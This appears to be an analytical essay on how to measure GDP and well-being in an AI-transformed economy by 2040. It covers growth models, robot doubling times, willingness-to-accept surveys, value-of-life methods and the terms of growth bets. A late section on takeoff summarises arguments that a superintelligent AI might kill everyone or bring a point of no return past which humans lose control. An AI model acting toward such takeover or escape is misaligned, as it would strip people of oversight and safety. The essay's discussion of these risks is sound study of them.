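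Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Output can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food or moving goods. It can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and live performance. As computing power becomes abundant, computers take on all the bottleneck work, because any of it left to people alone would become a weak link. Once that has happened, total output is

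Y = A(Q + H) + N.

Here Q is all the computing power in the economy, H is human labour measured by the computing power needed to replace it, A is the output from one unit of computing power, and N is the contribution of people in supplementary jobs. Q can grow without limit but H and N can't, so output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power.

Output grows faster if computers also do research. If β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and g is the growth rate of computing power, technology grows at a rate of g/β and output at

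g(1 + 1/β).

Even in Restrepo's model, growth in computing power understates growth in output once AI does science. If β is 3 and computing power grows by 30% a year, output grows by 40% a year.

Computing power has a much worse historical record as a unit of output. According to the figures Restrepo cites, the world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ today. That is a millionfold increase, or 36% a year, while world output a little more than tripled. This is consistent with the model, because computers could not yet do the bottleneck work. Until they can, growth in computing power should not be read as growth in output.

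How much work computers could do by 2040 depends largely on α, the computing power needed to replace one person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. If computing power keeps growing at its pace since 2007, it will reach about 3 × 10²³ operations a second in 2040. Even at the low estimate, that is about a third of a per cent of the computing power of 9.2 billion brains. If AI needed as much computing as a brain, people would still do nearly all the work. But it may need far less. A server with eight modern AI chips performs around 10¹⁶ operations a second and can work for many users at once. If replacing a person took 10¹⁴ operations a second, computers would supply about a quarter of the combined work of people and computers in 2040.

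The value of a computation, A, also changes before it settles at its final level. If hardware limits automation, A falls steadily. If software does, A can jump up each time someone works out how to automate another task. The recent rise in the rental price of three-year-old AI chips fits the second case. Restrepo's long-run result also assumes that α stops falling, which means that software has finished improving. Until then, better programs get more out of each operation, just as LEDs get more light out of each unit of electricity, and a count of operations misses this gain.

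The model also has a single final good, so it cannot show how new products and changing tastes affect real GDP. It explains what would drive growth in an automated economy, but not how to measure output without prices.

### Robots and their doubling time

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think the physical side of an AI boom has received too little attention. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they describe three stages. AI first directs human workers and makes them much more productive, then robot factories build more robot factories, and finally very small machines assemble things at close to physical limits. Growth can be faster in each stage than in the one before.

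Their argument extends the simple model in which machines build machines. It suggests a measure that needs no prices, the time the stock of robots takes to double. The table assumes a million general-purpose robots worldwide at the end of 2030, each using a kilowatt on average.

| Doubling time | Robots at the end of 2040 | Power they use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 million | 0.01 terawatts |
| 2 years | 32 million | 0.03 terawatts |
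| 1 year | 1 billion | 1 terawatt |
| 6 months | 1 trillion | 1,000 terawatts |

If the number of robots doubled every six months, the economy would reach a thousand terawatts by 2040 and produce the corresponding heat. If it doubled every two years, there would be fewer robots in 2040 than there are workers in Germany now. The uncertainty is at least this wide, because nobody has yet built a robot factory that runs and copies itself without people. Musk wants 80% of Tesla's value to come from humanoid robots, but the company has already had several delays in producing them, as Rogelberg notes.

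The number of robots is a poor measure of output for the same reason that energy is. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, but most of them were arms that repeat a few movements. One robot in 2040 might do the work of a hundred of them, so output could rise while the number of robots fell. To add different robots together, statisticians would need to know how much each kind is worth.

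A doubling time avoids this difficulty when everything in the economy grows at the same rate. If the numbers of robots, mines, power stations and chip factories all double in a year and their designs stay the same, output of every good doubles too. Real GDP therefore doubles whether statisticians use old prices, new prices or no market prices at all. The mathematician John von Neumann analysed economies of this kind in the 1930s, and they are the only setting in which a physical unit and an ideal GDP must agree. The agreement ends when designs improve or an essential part of the system grows more slowly than the rest.

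Such an economy would also reach its resource limits quickly. Trammell cites Davidson and Hadshar's claim that superintelligent robots told to copy themselves ever faster would probably get close to the reproduction rate of octopuses before natural resources ran short. At the rate he derives for such robots, with a fifth of output reinvested, energy use would take about ten months to grow from today's level to all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Trammell also says that robots might fill the world before they have invented the next, faster model, in which case resources would limit growth well before it reached that speed.

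### The question each unit answers

Trammell does recommend tracking energy consumption to see how quickly we "spend the cosmic endowment", meaning the finite resources that humanity might ever reach. The problem of the lamp doesn't arise here, because a star's energy is gone even if people wasted it. The same applies to heat, since the climate responds to the watts used, whatever people did with them. Kardashev's question was also of this type, because an astronomer searching for distant civilisations needs to know how much power they use, not how well they live.

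Computing power, adjusted for software improvements, is better for tracking how much work AI could do. It could also give early warning of fast growth, since companies must build chips before digital workers can use them. The doubling time of the whole robot industry, including its mines and power stations, is the most direct measure of how fast physical production can grow. Knowing it would also settle more of the disagreement about 2040 than knowing energy use or computing power, because most of the very high forecasts depend on it.

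Trammell doubts that any single number can answer all such questions, and these units are especially poor measures of how people live. In the thousand-terawatt economy, the average person's share is 111,000 watts. If robots use nearly all of it to build more robots, the average person could still be living on 2,400 watts, the same as today.

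## Measuring how well off people are instead

Most people who ask about GDP per capita in 2040 want to know how well people will live, but joules, computations and robots measure what machines do. Economists can try to measure well-being directly by finding out what people would pay, accept or risk for the lives they have. Other researchers leave money out and measure how long people live and how satisfied they are.

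### Equivalent variation

The equivalent variation is the extra money a person would need in 2025, to spend on 2025 goods at 2025 prices, to find her life then as good as her life in 2040. If a woman with an income of $68,000 in 2025 would need another $232,000 a year, life in 2040 is worth as much to her as an income of $300,000 in 2025.

This comparison avoids several problems of real GDP. It depends only on the two endpoints, and it doesn't require preferences to be homothetic. It also counts free services and better health. It uses no prices from 2040, so it would make sense even if people had stopped using money by then.

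Equivalent variation fails when today's goods can't match what the future offers. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, whose fortune was about 0.6% of British national income. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* recounts that he died in 1836, aged 58, of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Nobody could make antibiotics then, so no sum would have made up for not having them. If AI leads to a cure for a disease that is fatal today, the equivalent variation will be infinite for many of the people who have it.

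The measure becomes hard to interpret well before it becomes infinite. Suppose that 2025 goods can give a person a satisfaction score of at most 10, and that an income of c thousand dollars gives her

10c / (c + 68).

At $68,000 she scores 5. If life in 2040 gives her a score of 9, she would need $612,000 today to match it. A score of 9.9 would take $6.7 million, and no amount would give her a 10. Someone forecast to be "a hundred times richer" in this sense could therefore have a life only slightly better than someone forecast to be "nine times richer". The mean over a population is worse still, because one person with an infinite value makes it infinite. The median stays finite as long as most people have finite values.

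Economists can also reverse the question and ask how small the woman's income in 2040 could be before she would rather have her life in 2025. This version uses 2040 prices, and the answer is always finite because she can't lose more than everything she has. But if free medicine and free AI services made even a person with no income in 2040 better off than the woman was in 2025, the answer would be zero, and it would stay at zero however much better life became.

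### Paying people to give things up

Researchers can pay people to go without a particular good, though they can't offer anyone a life in 2040. The smallest payment a person would take is her willingness to accept, and it is the equivalent variation of having that good. It is also a way to measure consumer surplus, which is the most a person would pay for something minus its price. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that when people give up a good that costs money, they also stop paying for it, so the payment they ask for is already net of the price.

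GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, adds such values to GDP. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, designed it for new and free goods, which enter conventional GDP late or not at all. They wanted answers to have real consequences, because people can be careless about hypothetical offers. For smartphone cameras, they used a lottery at a university laboratory in the Netherlands. In such a lottery, a participant names the lowest price at which she would give up the good, and the organisers draw a price at random. If the draw is higher than her price, she receives the drawn amount and goes without the good. Otherwise she keeps it. Exaggerating can only hurt her, because she may miss an offer she would have preferred. If the camera is worth $50 to her and she asks for $80, a draw of $65 leaves her with the camera instead of the $65.

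They estimate that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US welfare growth between 2004 and 2017, and that improvements in smartphones added about 0.63 points. The smartphone figure is large compared with ordinary growth of 2%, but it comes from a laboratory sample that did not represent the population.

GDP includes free services through the advertising that pays for them, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that advertisers pay for the number of views, regardless of how much viewers benefit. A video that saves a few hundred people from a botched repair earns less than a mildly amusing one with a million viewers. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so advertising revenue captures none of its value.

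Estimates for other free services are much larger. The median user would need to be paid $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without digital maps, according to MIT Sloan, which reported on experiments published in 2019. Adding these figures together would not give the value of the internet. Someone who needs both a phone and a network connection might ask for $5,000 to give up either one, although losing both would be hardly worse than losing one, so adding the two answers would count the same benefit twice. For other pairs the total would be too low, because losing maps is worse for someone who can't search for directions either.

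Researchers also have to ask while people can still remember, or at least imagine, life without the good. Nobody collected such values when radio and television arrived, so GDP-B can't correct the growth figures for those years. Trammell notes that even perfect surveys would fill the gap that new goods leave in GDP but would not remove its path dependence.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

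*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from July 2025 and March 2026 that asked US users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a payment. Each respondent received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The choices were hypothetical, unlike those in the camera lottery.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
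| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen reports that the surplus had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the average user's valuation had fallen slightly since March. Consumers worldwide paid only an estimated $14.2 billion for such tools in 2025, so users seem to keep most of the benefit.

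The surplus rose 58% in a year, while the quality-adjusted output of the US AI sector grew about 27-fold in 2025, by the Bank of Canada working paper's estimate. The two measures differ because the surplus leaves out what businesses gain, but the contrast suggests that better benchmark scores bring much smaller improvements for the people who use the models.

The mean is over ten times the median because a minority of users value the tools far more than everyone else does. If 90 out of 100 users would give up chatbots for $10 a month and the other 10 wanted $4,410, the median would be $10 and the mean $450. In the March survey, 12% of respondents would not give up the tools even for $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted no value above $500, which lowers the mean.

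The cap matters more than it may seem. They assume that the share of users who refuse an offer of p dollars is

1 / (1 + (p/m)^b),

where m is the median and b describes how quickly refusals fall as offers rise. Their mean and median imply that b is about 0.41. For any b of one or less, the mean without a cap is infinite. With a cap of $3,300 instead of $500, the same curve gives a mean of about $450. It probably exaggerates the number of devoted users, since it predicts that about 18% would refuse $500.

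The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also forecast a mean of $450 a month for 2026. For 2030, the panel's median expert expects $1,500 a month if AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. The institute's own survey used higher offers than the Stanford one, so the gap between $124.50 and $450 doesn't necessarily mean that the experts think chatbots are more valuable than the Stanford respondents did. Panellists with high forecasts expected a growing group to pay extremely large amounts for access, while those with low forecasts expected new, casual users to pull the average down. They could both be right, and the mean would then depend on which group of users grew faster and be a poor guide to how much a typical user values access.

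At $1,500 a month, 115 million users would have a surplus of about $2.1 trillion a year, or 7% of current US GDP. That $18,000 a year per user is not directly comparable to the $17,530 for search engines, which is for the median user. The median chatbot user in March 2026 wanted about $140 a year, less than a hundredth of the search figure. Part of that difference may come from asking about one month instead of a year, because people can postpone things for a month.

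A more basic weakness of willingness to accept as a measure for 2040 is that it rises as people get richer. Someone who became ten times richer would ask for more money to give up the same chatbot, because each dollar would matter less to her. Surplus in dollars could therefore rise a great deal without anyone benefiting more from AI. Correcting for this requires knowing how much less a dollar matters to people as they get richer.

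### Inferring living standards from the value of life

Trammell and Jones make that correction using risks to life. Suppose workers need $1,000 more a year to take a job that kills one extra worker in 10,000 each year. Together, 10,000 such workers receive an extra $10 million for one extra expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

Let W be everything a person expects to get out of the rest of her life, with death counted as zero, and let m be what one more dollar of spending is worth to her on the same scale. The extra risk costs her W/10,000 and the extra pay brings her 1,000m. If she is just willing to take the job, the two are equal, and W/m is $10 million. In general,

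value of a statistical life = W / m, so W = value of a statistical life × m.

Nobody can observe m, but interest rates show how fast it changes. A person who saves a dollar gives up m today and gets back the dollar with interest next year. If she is saving the right amount for herself, the two are worth the same to her after allowing for impatience, and m changes by her rate of impatience minus the interest rate. So

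growth of W = growth of the value of life + ρ − i,

where ρ is the rate of impatience and i is the interest rate. If the value of life rises 6% a year, the interest rate is 4.7% and impatience is 1%, lifetime well-being grows by 2.3% a year. These are roughly the US averages for 1940 to 2024 in Trammell and Jones' slides, and over 84 years they give a sevenfold increase. A second estimate, which assumes that the value of life rose in proportion to income, gives a fivefold one.

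The standard method puts consumption into a fixed formula such as ln(c/1000), where c is yearly spending in dollars and a life on $1,000 a year is worth nothing. Under this formula, a fiftyfold increase in a person's spending from $68,000 makes each year of her life only 1.9 times as good. The calculation assumes that people in the future will simply buy more of what they already buy. If new goods such as antibiotics raise the limit on how good life can be, people will pay more to stay alive, and the method based on the value of life can measure that.

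The result depends heavily on the interest rate. Investors accept low returns on Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) because the bills are safe and easy to sell, so Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to get closer to the rate ordinary saving earns. Each additional percentage point divides the total gain since 1940 by 2.3. The table uses their second estimate.

| Interest rate | Lifetime well-being in 2024, as a multiple of 1940 |
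|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point (baseline) | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | about 1 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.4 |

The first estimate also varies oddly within the period, with well-being growing by 10.1% a year in the 1940s and 1.1% in the 1950s, then falling by 0.5% a year after 1980. The fall is probably due to mismatched data, since it would mean that Americans' lives were worth a fifth less to them in 2024 than in 1980. The values up to 1980 come from a study that applied one method to the wages of young men, whereas the value for 2024 is the $13.7 million that the Department of Transportation uses for everyone. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell doubts that much can be learned from joining the two.

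People may also have become more averse to death for reasons unrelated to better lives, such as a loss of belief in heaven. They may have misjudged how dangerous jobs were, or the value of an extra dollar may have fallen faster than savers expected. Trammell takes the result as a small piece of evidence for each of these explanations and for rapid growth in well-being. That seems about right. The method gives good reason to think the standard formula misses something large, but it can't yet be used to measure the size of the gap.

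### Which price failures the method survives

The formula needs a value of life and an interest rate in the same currency, but no price index, so nobody has to decide whether an AI memo is the same product as a lawyer's. If people expect all prices to halve, the value of life halves too, and interest rates adjust to make up for it.

| Price failure | Willingness to accept | Value of life |
|---|---|---|
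| General fall in prices | Works once researchers correct for the price level | Works if savers expected the fall |
| Free goods | Works | Works |
| Paid work that AI does for almost nothing | Works for households, misses business use | Works, but jobs may stop providing data |
| Goods without a market | Works only if the payment can buy something people want | Fails if people can't buy safety or save freely |
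| Monopoly prices | Works | Works |
| Induced wants | Overstates the benefit | Overstates it if people become more fearful |

The method still depends on people making certain choices with money. Much of the evidence on the value of life comes from wages in dangerous jobs. If robots did those jobs, economists would have to rely on surveys or on what people pay for safety at home. The method also needs the interest rate to reflect how fast a dollar loses value to ordinary savers. If households save mainly to get ahead of one another before transformative AI arrives, as in Maresca's model, the rate no longer measures that reliably.

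The method would fail completely in Musk's world of complete abundance. Trammell and Jones suggest that an extra dollar may already be worth close to nothing to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos. If it were worth nothing to anyone, people would pay any sum for a little more safety. The value of life would then be infinite and m would be zero, so their product would be undefined.

A forecast is possible for an economy that still uses money. If the value of life rises tenfold between 2025 and 2040, to $137 million, while interest rates average 10% and impatience stays at 1%, well-being grows by about 6.4% a year and reaches 2.6 times its starting level. If interest rates averaged 16.4%, the same tenfold rise would mean no improvement in well-being. W covers all of a person's remaining life, so it would jump as soon as people believed that a treatment for ageing was coming and drop if they began to fear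 a catastrophe. It measures people's prospects, which could differ greatly from how they are living during a transition to advanced AI.

A falling value of life would not necessarily mean people were worse off either. New goods could make an extra dollar so useful that people spent less on safety, even though their lives had improved.

### Measures without a common unit

Life expectancy, the average age people would reach if death rates stayed at this year's levels, can be measured without prices. In the United States it is about 79 years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects 85 in 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Worldwide, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Statisticians could check these forecasts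 even if money values had broken down. But longer lives are only one of the things people want, and most of what AI might do for work, art or friendship wouldn't show up in these measures.

Surveys of life satisfaction are meant to cover everything that affects how well off people are. The Gallup World Poll asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The world average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely moved in over a decade. In most groups of forecasters and most scenarios, the panel's median forecast for 2040 is about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI advances, and no median exceeds 6.1. Forecasters pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic had hardly changed the average. Some expected the gains from AI to go to a few people, or feared a "crisis in human purpose".

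These forecasts are compatible with large improvements in people's lives. If AI makes a better life possible, the top of the ladder moves up, and someone whose life has improved just as much will still answer 5. But average answers range from above 7 in the Nordic countries to below 2 in Afghanistan, a gap that would be much smaller if people judged themselves only against what was normal around them. So if poor countries came to live as Denmark does now, the world average should be well above 5.5. Forecasters who expect rapid progress and a flat average must think that the gains won't spread that far, or that something else will get worse.

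Ruan would replace the single number with a profile of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. In Flourishing Value Theory, the value of a product or policy is the difference it makes to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Prices, profits and GDP remain useful as partial signals. The theory also gives weight to who gains and to whether people can still refuse, leave or change their minds. The last criterion responds to willingness-to-accept studies, in which an app that is hard to quit would look very valuable.

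The theory differs most from ordinary cost-benefit analysis in how it treats losses. Suppose an AI system raises a town's health score from 5 to 9 but lowers people's control over their own lives from 5 to 2. The average of the two scores would rise from 5 to 5.5. But if the town had agreed that control must not fall below 3, Ruan's rule would reject the system, however large the health gain. The rule allows trade-offs above such minimums.

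Ruan deliberately gives no formula and leaves the choice of dimensions, weights and minimums to a public process. That is reasonable for a town deciding whether to adopt a system, but so far the theory can't produce a figure for 2040. Two groups that applied it to the same future could also reach opposite conclusions. Otto Neurath's planners, who were supposed to compare whole lists of food, housing and illness, faced the same difficulty.

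### One index or several

The panel's forecasts are a good argument against a single index. Under rapid progress, the median expert expects faster economic growth, much longer lives and almost unchanged satisfaction. Whether such a world is much better than today's depends on how much weight each part gets, and an average would hide the disagreement. Adding components to a measure of income, as the human development index does with life expectancy and education, doesn't solve this. Trammell points out that any index built on real consumption also inherits its path dependence. To track well-being, he would instead use an improved version of the value-of-life method.

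On the other hand, people have to make trade-offs whether or not anyone writes down the weights. A government that funds a hospital instead of a tax cut has implicitly weighed health against income. With ten separate indicators, politicians and companies can also cite whichever one has improved.

Economists have learned things from single indices of well-being that they could not learn from GDP alone. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow's index adds lifespan, leisure and inequality to consumption. *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* (Bunker, 2016) reports that this index grew by 3% a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, while income grew by 2%. At 3%, living standards double every 24 years instead of every 36. The OECD working paper *Multi-dimensional Living Standards* assigns money values to longevity and unemployment, and also finds faster growth than in GDP. Longer lives contributed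 almost as much as higher incomes, while rising inequality reduced the total.

The weights in such an index can depend on a single assumption. Suppose an index multiplies life expectancy by ln(c/1000), the formula from the standard method, which assumes that life is worth nothing at $1,000 a year. For a person who spends $68,000 a year, doubling her spending raises the index by 16%, while raising life expectancy from 79 to 95 raises it by 20%. If life is instead assumed to be worth nothing at $10,000 a year, doubling her spending raises the index by 36%, which is more than the longer life adds. An index is still useful for comparing futures if its makers publish the weights, because readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

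## Writing a 2040 question that can still be answered

Two people can agree about everything that will happen by 2040 and still give different answers to "What will GDP per capita be in 2040?" because the question doesn't specify a country, a unit, a condition or a statistic. If AI transforms the economy, it may also be unclear whom to count in the population, which activity to include and who will publish the figure.

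### Who counts

World GDP was about $120 trillion in 2025, according to Gallup's *The Coming $100 Trillion*, or roughly $14,600 for each of 8.2 billion people. Suppose it reaches $1,200 trillion in 2040, in 2025 dollars, in a world of 8 billion people and 80 billion digital workers. GDP per capita is then $150,000, about ten times today's, if only humans are counted, and about $13,600, slightly below today's, if digital workers are counted too.

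The numerator, GDP, can change too. Suppose each digital worker needs $5,000 of electricity and rented computing a year, or $400 trillion in total. If digital workers are equipment, their owners buy the electricity and computing as inputs, like a baker's flour, and the $1,200 trillion of final goods already includes the cost. If digital workers are legally persons, companies might pay them $400 trillion in wages, which they would spend on the same electricity and computing. Statisticians would count that spending as household consumption, and GDP would be $1,600 trillion, even though the machines did the same work.

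| | GDP | Per human | Per human or digital worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital workers are equipment | $1,200 trillion | $150,000 | $13,600 |
| Digital workers are consumers | $1,600 trillion | $200,000 | $18,200 |

Treating digital workers as equipment throughout gives $150,000, and treating them as persons throughout gives $18,200. The other two figures mix the two treatments, which can easily happen if a question specifies only the denominator.

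Economic historians have had to decide whether to count people whom the law treated as property. Stanley Engerman estimated income per person in the American South in 1860 at about $103 counting enslaved people, and about $150 counting only free people and deducting the cost of keeping the enslaved as an input. The North's figure was a little over $140 either way, so the South was either a quarter poorer than the North or slightly richer. The $150 figure describes only how free Southerners lived. A 2040 figure for humans alone would have the same defect if AI systems turned out to have lives that matter, but it would still answer a question about humans.

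Forecasters disagree widely about how large the extra population might be. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people* (2024), the median forecast is 375,000 digital people, which would hardly affect an average over nearly 9 billion humans. The middle half of the distribution runs from about 660 digital people to 377 million, and forecasters give a 3.2% chance that there will be more than 10 quadrillion, which is over a million for each human.

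### Where the economy ends

The World Bank definition that accompanies FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* describes GDP as the total value created by "all resident producers". The output of solar panels that an American company ran on the Moon would normally count towards American GDP. But an AI system could run a business from rented servers in a dozen countries without registering it anywhere, and that business might be resident nowhere. Its output would then be missing from world GDP, which statisticians calculate by adding up national figures.

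Countries can also break up or merge. Economic historians still estimate output for the territory of the former Soviet Union by adding up the output of the countries that replaced it. A question about the United States could use the same rule, with the territory fixed as of a given date, but someone would still have to collect the figures.

### The terms of existing bets and questions

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed on a bet, which three other people joined. The terms, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), are unusually careful. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per capita in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level reached in any quarter at least a year earlier. Otherwise Moll's side wins. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's side. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet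 on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll.

Measuring growth from the peak excludes rebounds from a recession. Because the threshold is a percentage, changing the base year for prices can't move it, though it could move a threshold of $100,000. The population count includes only humans. If a BEA release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the question resolves on BEA's third estimate for that quarter.

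There are still gaps:

- The bet settles as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions can't reopen it. A revision in 2032 that raised growth for 2029 to 16% could therefore win the bet for MacAskill's side, but a revision downwards after settlement wouldn't help Moll's.
- A third estimate may not exist. After the government shutdown of late 2025, BEA published two estimates for the third quarter instead of the usual three.
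- The terms fix the denominator but not the numerator. In the example above, legal personhood for digital workers would raise GDP per human by a third, more than twice what MacAskill's side needs, unless BEA also revised the earlier figures.
- If BEA abandons the series, an arbiter decides, but the two sides haven't named one or agreed on a method.

An arbiter without a method could struggle. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes a bet that relies on judgement from the start. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if real world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. They chose to measure output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", with Caplan as the judge and three named substitutes. Caplan will count production in space by AI systems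 that belong to no country, even if no human buys any of it.

This covers cases where the agency or the country is missing, but it requires trusting one of the two bettors. It also doesn't settle which index to use. In the earlier example of an economy of computing and haircuts, output grew by a factor of 2.1 at new prices, 10 on the Fisher index and 51 at old prices, so an honest judge could rule either way on whether it had quadrupled.

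Terms on prediction sites are often looser. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a question on the play-money site Manifold, defines world output as the combined gross national product of all countries at market value. Output must exceed 130% of its previous peak, for example by rising from $100 trillion to more than $130 trillion. Neither the definition nor the example mentions inflation so, taken literally, the terms would be met by 3% real growth and a 27% rise in prices. They would also exclude an AI business that belonged to no country, however fast it grew.

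Another Manifold question, *When AI has achieved AGI, will U.S. nominal GDP at least double*, covers the ten years after AGI arrives. Because it uses nominal GDP, inflation alone could make the answer yes. US nominal GDP rose about 2.7-fold between 1970 and 1980, mainly because prices rose. The ten years begin after a widely recognised declaration that AI has achieved AGI or passed the Turing test. Passing the Turing test is much easier, and researchers reported in 2025 that a language model had done it. The baseline is the first full calendar year after the declaration. If the declaration came early in 2030 and output doubled by the end of that year, the baseline would be 2031 and the doubling would not count.

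Fixing a price year is necessary but doesn't guarantee a meaningful answer. Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) is answered in trillions of 2020 dollars, and the median forecast is 348 trillion. Metaculus' *What will be the largest real Gross World Product* (2021) covers the next billion years in the same unit, with a median forecast of 4.1 × 10¹⁶ trillion. Prices from 2020 can hardly describe such an economy, and the site plans to resolve the question in 9999, long before the period ends.

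### GDP as a yardstick for AI

People also use output forecasts to date the arrival of powerful AI or to describe how suddenly it will come. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year. Metaculus forecasters give Christiano's condition a 57% chance and a four-year doubling before 2050 a 43% chance, according to *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022).

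Taken literally, the condition holds for almost any economy that never shrinks. If output doubles in one year, it has also at least doubled over the four years that end on the same day. Christiano presumably means that the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins. The two readings can give different answers. Suppose AI makes up 1% of the world economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows 2%. World output grows 11% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. The first four-year doubling ends just before the close of the second year. The first one-year doubling ends about two months later, but because it began early in the second year, before the four-year doubling ended, the takeoff is slow on the literal reading and fast on the stricter one.

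*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI can improve gradually and still show up in GDP suddenly, because it starts as such a small share of the economy.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks somebody will build a slightly worse system before an extremely capable one, and the slightly worse system will already transform the economy. History gives this some support. AI Impacts, a research project, looked for doublings of world output that were not preceded by a doubling over an interval four times as long. It found only two, both before 3000 BC.

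The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in a published discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expects world GDP to stay on trend until a superintelligent AI kills everyone. He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect, since chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have no space programme. He also argues that regulation slows everything else, so AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes most of a year. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* adds that governments may keep strong AI out of sectors such as housing and medicine, which would leave GDP almost unchanged.

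In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that what matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI progress causes both this loss and faster growth, but the two may result from different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but it might be worth the cost to a political faction as a secret strategist. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that it adds little to output.

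Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't take off until around 1850. A commenter on his post replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, compared with about 0.08% for the world between 1000 BC and AD 1000. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example. In a later review of the post, he wrote that Christiano was still unconvinced, partly because Christiano expects companies to be able to deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies, within the months or years before much better versions exist.

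So far, the evidence supports Kokotajlo on the delay. AI has improved very quickly since 2025, while US GDP per capita has kept growing at an ordinary pace. This makes GDP a poor early warning, though it doesn't show that a point of no return will come before growth speeds up. Someone who gives a low forecast for 2040 may expect weak AI, slow adoption, or powerful AI that governments keep to themselves.

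Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by whether smaller failures come first, how varied the leading AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects lead the field, and how strange the world has become. These criteria matter more for safety but are harder to score. As a compromise, Ajeya Cotra suggests on the blog Planned Obsolescence asking how many years' worth of progress at the old human pace physical technologies such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year.

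### Bets that pay out in a richer world

A prize in dollars may be a poor reward for predicting abundance. In the Moll–MacAskill bet, each dollar on fast growth wins four, so the bet is normally worth taking for anyone who gives fast growth more than a 20% chance. But suppose the winner will be k times as rich if growth is fast, and a dollar will then be worth 1/k as much to her. She gains the equivalent of 4/k if she wins and gives up 1 if she loses, so she breaks even at a probability of

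k / (k + 4).

If she expects fast growth to make her twice as rich, she should take the bet only if she thinks fast growth is at least 33% likely. That threshold rises to 56% if she expects to be five times as rich, and to 93% at fifty times. Someone who is 90% sure of fiftyfold growth should therefore refuse the bet, and an observer who treated the odds as a probability would conclude from her refusal that she thinks fast growth is less than 20% likely.

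The same distortion affects market prices. Chow and colleagues note that interest rates reflect investors' probabilities reweighted by how much money will matter to them in each outcome. New goods could make money matter more, but a contributor to the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* expects it to matter less, which seems the better guess for most investors.

Moll and MacAskill's bet limits the problem with a low threshold and an early end date. If the winner is only 15% richer, the break-even probability is 22%. They also link the stakes to consumer prices, which protects against inflation but not against abundance. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, which helps if that work is still as urgent after growth has taken off.

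Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a better remedy for large changes. His opponent, Matthew Barnett, wins if real world output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in any year before 2043. The stakes are S&P 500 shares worth $2,000 and $500 at their July 2023 price, because $2,000 in cash would be trivial if Barnett were right. If the shares' value grows by the same factor as the winner's wealth, the two effects cancel and the break-even probability returns to 20%. They would not cancel if most profits went to companies outside the index. Barnett can also win a similar bet with Ted Sanders if world energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30%, so a physical measure could settle that bet if output figures could not.

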